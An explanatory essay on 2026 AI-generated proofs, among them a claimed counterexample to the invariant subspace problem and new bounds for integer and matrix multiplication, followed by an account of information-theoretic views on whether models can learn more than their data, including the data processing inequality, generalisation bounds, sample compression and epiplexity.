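Forgotten solutions were not unusual on Bloom's list. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of them years earlier. Few mathematicians had looked at the more obscure problems, so a solution could easily go unnoticed. This is much less likely for a famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

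### An operator without an invariant subspace

The invariant subspace problem is one of these famous problems. A reflection of a flat sheet moves most points but leaves the mirror line in place. In any finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation that uses complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space.

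The standard example of such a space is the set of all infinite lists of numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. One operator shifts every number one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. Any list that starts with zero still starts with zero after the shift, so those lists form an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator has a closed invariant subspace other than the one containing only the zero list and the whole space itself. "Bounded" means that the operator never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor, and "closed" means that the subspace contains all its limits.

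On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it. Claude built an operator with no invariant subspace from a series of simpler operators on larger and larger finite spaces. Assuming that the final operator has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

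Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. This doesn't establish that the statement proved is the one people meant, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes small differences between the Lean version and the paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent check of the statement. The auditors traced it back to its basic definitions and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. This matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s. The auditors then rebuilt the proof, and three separate checking programs accepted it. Removing the word "closed" makes the statement false, and when the auditors did this, the proof no longer worked.

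So Claude's training data contained no copy of the proof. The proof even contradicts the published claims about Hilbert spaces. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every operator has an invariant subspace, but withdrew it when a gap was found. Enflo made the same claim in a 2023 preprint.

Claude had help with the method from a construction it read on 5 November, while working on the problem. The construction came from a result that OpenAI's model had produced in October about hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant for an operator if the operator and every operator that commutes with it map the subspace into itself. Two operators commute if applying them in either order has the same effect. An operator can have ordinary invariant subspaces without having hyperinvariant ones, so OpenAI's model had solved an easier problem.

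OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks apart using projections that commute with the operator. If a projection *P* commutes with an operator *T*, then *T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*), so *T* maps the range of *P* into itself. This makes the range an invariant subspace, which Claude had to avoid. Claude instead linked copies of the same block by making small changes to the operator. This was a real change to the method, although the starting point came from a text that Claude read during the attempt.

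### Answers that experts did not expect

Some of the 2026 results contradicted what most experts believed, whereas a model that mostly averages what people have written would tend to agree with them. In October, OpenAI published an algorithm that multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that mathematicians widely believed *n* log *n* to be the best possible. He adds that most of OpenAI's other surprising results "were at least supposed to be true", but "This one was not." Harvey, who helped to find the previous best algorithm, credits the model with "brilliant ideas" as well as perseverance.

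Matrix multiplication was a similar case. The time needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n* to some power, and in November OpenAI proved that the lowest possible power is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. He was even more surprised that the model could prove the power must be greater than 2 at all, which he had expected to be nearly as hard as settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

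On the same day, OpenAI settled a closely related question about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The usual method, the fast Fourier transform, dates from 1965 and takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the new result, which applies to methods where each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The minimum is about

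$$N\sqrt{\log N},$$

apart from factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of the logarithm. For a million samples, log *N* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

The faster method transforms many signals together. It uses a polynomial to predict almost all of the results, then corrects the few that it gets wrong. The proof that no method can be much faster departs further from earlier work, which had proved such limits only for restricted methods, such as those that ban large constants. The new proof has no such restriction. OpenAI checked both results in Lean. A blogger rebuilt the proof within a day and confirmed that the checker rejected a deliberately false version of the theorem.

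A model that repeated the prevailing view would have been wrong about both kinds of multiplication, so these results are good evidence against the idea that such models can only average human opinion. They don't show that the model had a new concept before it started, because a long enough search can also lead to an answer nobody expected.

### Where the ideas came from

Some AI proofs are clearly new combinations of known results. Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Claude made progress on a weaker, related question. The hypothesis states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic reports that Claude raised the figure to 67.2% by combining two recent lines of work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It describes part of the calculation as "no surprise in analytic number theory".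 The new argument had to consider zeros on and off the line together, and Anthropic credits Claude with "the courage to treat the entire space" at once.

Calling this recombination doesn't explain how Claude selected which theorems to combine. Ten thousand known theorems can form about 167 billion sets of three, and a mathematician who spent one minute on each set would need more than 300,000 years to go through them all.

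A model can try far more combinations than a person. Anthropic reports that Claude's result on the zeros took two sessions and 31 million tokens of output, which is roughly as much text as 200 novels. Even a search this large needs guidance. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten reasonable options at each step and only one that works. A program that chooses at random will complete the proof about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, it will succeed about once in 200 attempts, and a proof checker can discard the other 199. The search can then find a proof that the model would probably miss on any single attempt, but it is practical only because of what the model already knows.

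Announcements of new proofs rarely include how often the same model fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Bloom had chosen the 68 for their interest and difficulty from the 652 unsolved problems on his site (Epoch AI's count), so the 3% is not a success rate for open problems in general.

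Reinforcement learning is another possible source of new methods. AlphaZero learned this way, by trying moves and adjusting its network according to the results. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. These models learn partly from their own successful attempts, which may contain methods that no person has written down. A method can then be present in the training data but absent from all human writing. This may have happened with the recent proofs, but outsiders can't easily tell. The October results, for example, came from an unreleased model, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the papers on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website.

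A model's weights could also contain a mathematical concept that people did not have. Establishing this would require tests like those on AlphaZero, in which researchers found a candidate concept inside the network and taught it to another network. A correct proof isn't enough, because readers can check every line without learning anything about the network that wrote it.

It would also help to know whether a model can reuse an idea on a different problem. OpenAI's limits for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform both rely on a new way of assigning "prices" to tables of numbers, which Maier traces to a companion paper. The same method therefore helped settle two old questions. But the model could have read about the method in the companion paper while working on the Fourier transform, just as Claude read OpenAI's construction, so the idea may not have been in its weights.

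## Can a model contain more information than its data?

The counterexample that Anthropic's model found for the invariant subspace problem was new to mathematicians, but it followed from definitions and axioms they already had. Whether the model added any information depends on what "information" means. In the sense that engineers have used since the 1940s, a trained model can't contain more information about the world than its data and designers supplied. A theory published in 2026 instead measures what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. By that measure, a model can contain more information than the program that produced the data.

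### Facts that computation can't add

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides one bit. The mutual information between two things, written *I*(*A*;*B*), is the average number of bits you learn about one by seeing the other.

Let *F* be a fact about the world, *S* the training set and *M* the trained model. If training uses only *S* and random numbers that have nothing to do with *F*, then

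$$I(F;M)\le I(F;S).$$

Processing data can't add information about their source. This result, the data processing inequality, explains why a model can't learn what its data do not imply. The distances between the forty towns are the same on the map and its mirror image, so they carry no information about which side the coast is on. If east and west are equally likely, a model trained on the distances will be right about half the time over many such countries, whatever the training method. A designer who knows that the coast lies to the east can build this into the model, which will then be right, but the information came from the designer. Anything the model later looks up or measures also counts as data.

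A model can still be more accurate than any of its sources. Suppose three witnesses answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 75% of the time. One answer provides 0.19 bits of information about the correct answer, and all three together provide 0.45. A model that takes a majority vote is right 84% of the time and provides 0.37 bits, about twice as much as any one witness but less than the three together. The same limit applied to the chess models that outplayed the people they learned from.

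The inequality doesn't limit mathematical discovery either. A theorem follows from its axioms, so someone who knew the axioms and had unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it, and its Shannon information given the axioms is zero. A model that proves the theorem gains no Shannon information, however hard the proof was to find.

Another classical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, has the same difficulty. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running a program *f* on the data can raise this only by about the length of *f*:

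$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c,$$

where *c* is a constant. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out how strange the consequences are. AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of weights, yet by this measure it contains little more than the rules of chess and a short training program. They argue that both classical measures miss what AlphaZero learned because they assume an observer who can do any amount of computing.

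### Keeping less of the sample

Information theory also has something to say about ordinary held-out inputs. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, looked at how much a model reveals about the particular examples used to train it. They proved that the average difference between its error on new inputs and its error on the training set satisfies

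$$\big|\text{average gap}\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(S;M)}.$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and σ describes how much the error can vary between examples. If every answer is either right or wrong, σ is at most ½. The unit of information is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a learner uses 10,000 examples to choose one of 1,024 rules. Its choice can carry at most 10 bits about the examples, so the average gap is at most 1.9 percentage points. If the labels are random and a learner memorises all 10,000, the model carries at least 10,000 bits about its sample, and the formula allows a gap of 59 points. The real gap is 50 points, because the model gets every training example right and half of the new ones.

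A rule can fit its own sample unusually well only if the sample influenced the choice of rule. A learner that ignores its data has no gap between its performance on the sample and on new data, but it is useless. Xu and Raginsky therefore treat learning as a balance between fitting the sample and depending on it too much, and show that adding random noise during training can control this balance.

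The theorem's upper limit on the gap is lower for models that contain less about their examples, which seems to reverse the usual claim about generalisation. But the actual gap can be well below that limit. A program that stores every MNIST training picture still labels about 97% of new digits correctly.

Later work has brought the bound closer to what happens in practice. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) tightens the upper limit on the gap by measuring the information about one training example at a time. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) observes that weights may hold information about the training set that the model never uses in its predictions, so it measures the information in the predictions instead. The original bound is especially poorly suited to training methods without randomness, because the exact weights might reveal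 the entire sample. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) derives versions that still work in that case.

All these results assume that the new inputs come from the same source as the training set. They don't apply to the cat photograph with a yellow top-left pixel when every training photograph had a red one.

### Rebuilding a rule from one example

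Domingos's formula expressed each prediction as a sum over all the training examples. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had asked in 1986 how few examples would be enough.

Suppose a training set contains the numbers 2, 5, 9 and 14, labelled "no", and 17, 23 and 40, labelled "yes". The true rule labels every number from some threshold upwards "yes" and every number below it "no". A program called a compressor keeps only the smallest "yes", 17. A second program, the reconstructor, receives only the 17. It labels everything from 17 upwards "yes" and everything below 17 "no", which recovers all seven labels. The true threshold could be anywhere above 14 and up to 17, so the rebuilt rule may be wrong about 15 or 16.

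A pair of programs that can do this for every possible sample is called a sample compression scheme. Its size is the largest number of examples it ever keeps, plus any extra bits the compressor sends. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which the true rule is "inside a certain upright rectangle" and the compressor needs at most four points, one for each side.

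Littlestone and Warmuth proved that learners of this kind generalise. In the threshold example, once the compressor has chosen which number to keep, the rule depends on that number alone, and the other examples act as a test. If a rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all inputs, it will pass a test on *n* − 1 random examples with a probability of less than (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹. The compressor had *n* examples to choose from, so the chance that any of the *n* possible rules is this bad and still passes is at most

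$$n\,(1-\epsilon)^{\,n-1}.$$

With 1,000 examples and an ε of 1%, this is 4.4%, so a learner that can rebuild all its labels from one example will usually be right on at least 99% of new inputs from the same source.

The rebuilt rule combines the number 17 with the instruction to put the threshold at the smallest "yes". That instruction is an inductive bias, which the designer supplied before seeing any data. A single example can also pick out a rule from a larger set than a fixed number of bits can. Cai and colleagues note that a message of limited length can pick out only finitely many rules, whereas a threshold can lie at any point on the line.

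Proving that learning always allows compression took much longer. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that for yes-or-no labels, any set of candidate rules with VC dimension *d* has a compression scheme whose size does not grow with the sample. Their compressor keeps several small groups of examples, and the reconstructor trains a rule on each group and takes a majority vote of the rules. But the number of examples kept could be exponential in *d*. In November 2026, a system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reduced this bound to roughly *d*² (log *d*)², the result that Cai and colleagues published.

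Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that keeping a number of examples proportional to *d* would always be enough, but researchers still don't know whether this is true. The number of examples a learner needs is also roughly proportional to *d*. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that a proof would therefore mean *d* controls both how much data a learner needs and how much of it the learner has to keep.

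These theorems prove that a compression scheme exists, not that ordinary training finds it or that anyone could run it in a reasonable time, so they don't show that a trained neural network depends on only a few of its examples. A network that can fit any labels on 50,000 pictures has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, and the square of that is 2.5 billion, so the new result allows the compressor to keep every picture. Cai and colleagues also cite a proof that some problems with infinitely many possible labels are learnable even though they have no compression scheme of limited size.

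### When predicting is harder than writing

None of these results shows what abilities a model needs to predict its data. Some people argue that it may need abilities that nobody used to produce that data.

Finzi and colleagues quote a version of the argument that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave in 2019. Near the end of a murder mystery, the text reveals the murderer's name. A model that can predict the name must have worked out who did it from the evidence. The author may never have done this, because an author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues.

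*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with a medical report that describes a patient's confusion and tremors and then gives the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor only had to copy down a measurement, but a model that predicts the next word has to predict from the symptoms whether the level was "elevated" or "normal". Suppose it gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal". Training then adjusts the weights slightly in favour of whatever had pointed to "normal", and over many reports these adjustments reward medical knowledge.

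In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a model faces a harder task than the people whose text it predicts. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, then the primes. A person can write "8,051 = 83 × 97" just by multiplying, but a model predicting what follows "8,051 =" has to find the factors, which becomes extremely difficult for large numbers. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to a set of physical laws and the characters in its text to things that happen under those laws. On this view, the ability of the best author in the training data does not limit what a model could learn from all the texts together.

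The argument is correct that no general rule limits a predictor to the skills of the people whose writing it predicts. But it describes what perfect prediction would require, and real models predict imperfectly. Yudkowsky does not expect a language model to factor large numbers, for example. A model can also improve its guess about the culprit in the murder mystery without reasoning from the clues, by learning that the most obvious suspect is usually innocent.

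Like other rare situations, naming the murderer has very little effect on a model's average error. With five equally likely suspects, solving the case reduces the model's total error over a whole novel by only about 2.3 bits. A direct test of whether a model names the murderer in new mysteries with unusual solutions would therefore be much better evidence than a low average error.

### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

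Finzi and colleagues tried to formalise this argument mathematically. They define a quantity called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which depends on how much computing the learner can do.

Imagine sending a dataset to someone in as few bits as possible. You first send a program that gives a probability to every possible dataset, and then use those probabilities to encode the actual one. A more complicated program takes more bits to send, but may save more in the second part by making better predictions. The program also has to finish within a time limit, *T*. Among the programs that do, the best one is

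$$P^{*}=\underset{P}{\arg\min}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\},$$

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and *X* is the data. The two parts of the message then have separate names:

$$\text{epiplexity}=|P^{*}|,\qquad \text{time-bounded entropy}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^{*}(X)}\right].$$

Epiplexity is the structure that a learner can extract within a time limit, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every sequence the same probability. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very little of either.

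Pseudorandom numbers show why the time limit matters. A secure generator can turn a secret 256-bit key into a million random-looking digits. The output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the key determines all of it. But for a learner with too little time to recover the key, the output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Computation alone has therefore created information for this learner, although none of it is learnable. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

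Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate adds up how much the error on each new example exceeds the final error. If the errors on four successive examples are 9, 6, 5 and 5 bits, the estimate is 4 + 1 + 0 + 0, or 5 bits. With random data the error never falls, and with very simple data it falls at once, so both give low estimates. A more rigorous method trains a student network on examples produced by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. The simpler estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

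### Three short programs with different results

Finzi and colleagues first used these methods on elementary cellular automata, which are some of the simplest programs that can produce complicated patterns. Each one is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 256 possible rules.

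They gave networks a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the same row 48 steps later.

| Rule | New value of a cell | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | The error quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | The error did not fall | High | Low |
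| 54 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the cell is 1; either neighbour is 1 | The error fell slowly throughout | Medium | High |

Rule 15 shifts the row and reverses every value at each step, so after 48 steps the reversals cancel out and only the shift remains. Rule 30 mixes the values so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces small moving patterns that collide in regular ways, which a network can learn to recognise.

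The three cases are identical in Shannon's sense. In each, the first row and the rule determine the last row exactly, so the last row adds no information to them. The programs are also equally short. Only a measure that accounts for the learner's computing power can explain why the networks learned so much more from one of them than from the others.

Epiplexity can fall as computing power increases. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly and others also wrote out intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computing, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly became the better method, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, so they no longer needed a large collection of facts about moving patterns, which was useful only to networks with too little computing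 power to apply the rule this way.

### A strategy the generator never used

In the experiments most like the murder mystery, the network saw only part of the evidence. In the first, the program applied rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells. The network saw the starting row without its first few cells and had to predict the final row one cell at a time.

If *h* cells are missing, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows, or 32 when *h* is five. A predictor can compute the outcome of each and discard those that disagree with the cells revealed so far. The program that produced the data never had to do this, because it had the whole starting row. The networks' error fell to *h* bits, the lowest value possible, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with *h*, as one would expect if the networks were checking every candidate. Their estimated epiplexity also rose with *h*.

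The second experiment used Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. For each sequence, the program chose a random table of next-symbol probabilities for eight symbols and used it to generate 512 symbols. The researchers removed the probabilities for *h* of the eight symbols from the table, then gave the network the table followed by the sequence.

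A predictor can look up the probabilities that are still in the table, but it has to estimate the others from the sequence. For example, if the table has no entry for C, and C has so far led to D six times and A twice, a reasonable estimate is that D follows C about 75% of the time. The generating program had the full table, so it never needed to count anything.

When only some of the table's entries were missing, the networks' final error matched the theoretical value for a predictor that uses both methods. The networks learned to use the table before they learned to count. Their epiplexity was higher than when the table was complete or entirely missing, cases in which one method is enough.

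This is good evidence that a model can learn a strategy that the program generating its data never used. However, the evidence comes from the size of the error, and another method that makes the same predictions would have the same error. Intervening on the part of the network that seems to do the counting would test this more directly.

The data processing inequality still holds here, so the network's estimates can't be more informative about the missing probabilities than the sequence is. Counting recovers some of the information that each sequence carries about them. The training set implies the counting method without stating it, because across thousands of sequences, what followed a symbol earlier helps to predict what follows it later. Unlike the generating program, the network has a procedure for using the information in each sequence.

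### Limits of epiplexity

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. By Shannon's measure, both formats contain the same total information. The position-first format is harder to predict, because the network has to infer how the game reached that position, and it had the higher epiplexity. After further training, networks first trained on it were better at judging which side was ahead, but equally good at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

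The theory also proves less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues assume that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and prove that epiplexity can then grow with the size of the data. They can guarantee only logarithmic growth, which they call a very modest amount of structure. They think the best predictor can probably be arbitrarily longer than the program that generated its data, even when the predictor has more time to run, but they have not proved it.

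The simpler estimate isn't fully justified, because it subtracts one upper limit from another, which doesn't give an upper limit on the difference, and it doesn't guarantee that the resulting program would run within the time limit. Both estimates also depend on the networks used. A network that learns an easy pattern slowly will seem to have extracted more from it than one that learns it quickly. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for the model size and training length that give the shortest total message, but they can try only a small share of the possible designs.

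Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to financial markets, notes that a risk model can learn a lot from the output of a market-crisis simulator, but that the epiplexity of this output can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's source code. Similarly, the patterns produced by rule 54 are worth learning only for a learner that doesn't know the rule or lacks the compute to run it.

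### Two kinds of "more"

People who say that a model can't contain more information than its data and people who say that it can may both be right, because they are measuring different things. The data processing inequality applies to the information a model provides about facts that were uncertain. Epiplexity measures the length of the procedure that a limited learner needs to make good predictions, and no theorem requires this procedure to exist already in the process that produced the data.

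Two murder mysteries each have five suspects. In the first, the author leaves no clues and draws the murderer's name from a hat before writing the last chapter. The earlier chapters contain no information about the answer, so no model can name the murderer more than one time in five on average. In the second, the clues rule out everyone but the gardener. In Shannon's sense, the text already contains the answer, so a model that names the gardener adds no information. But the model still needs a method for working out the answer from the clues, such as checking each alibi against the time of death, and the author could have written the book without using one.
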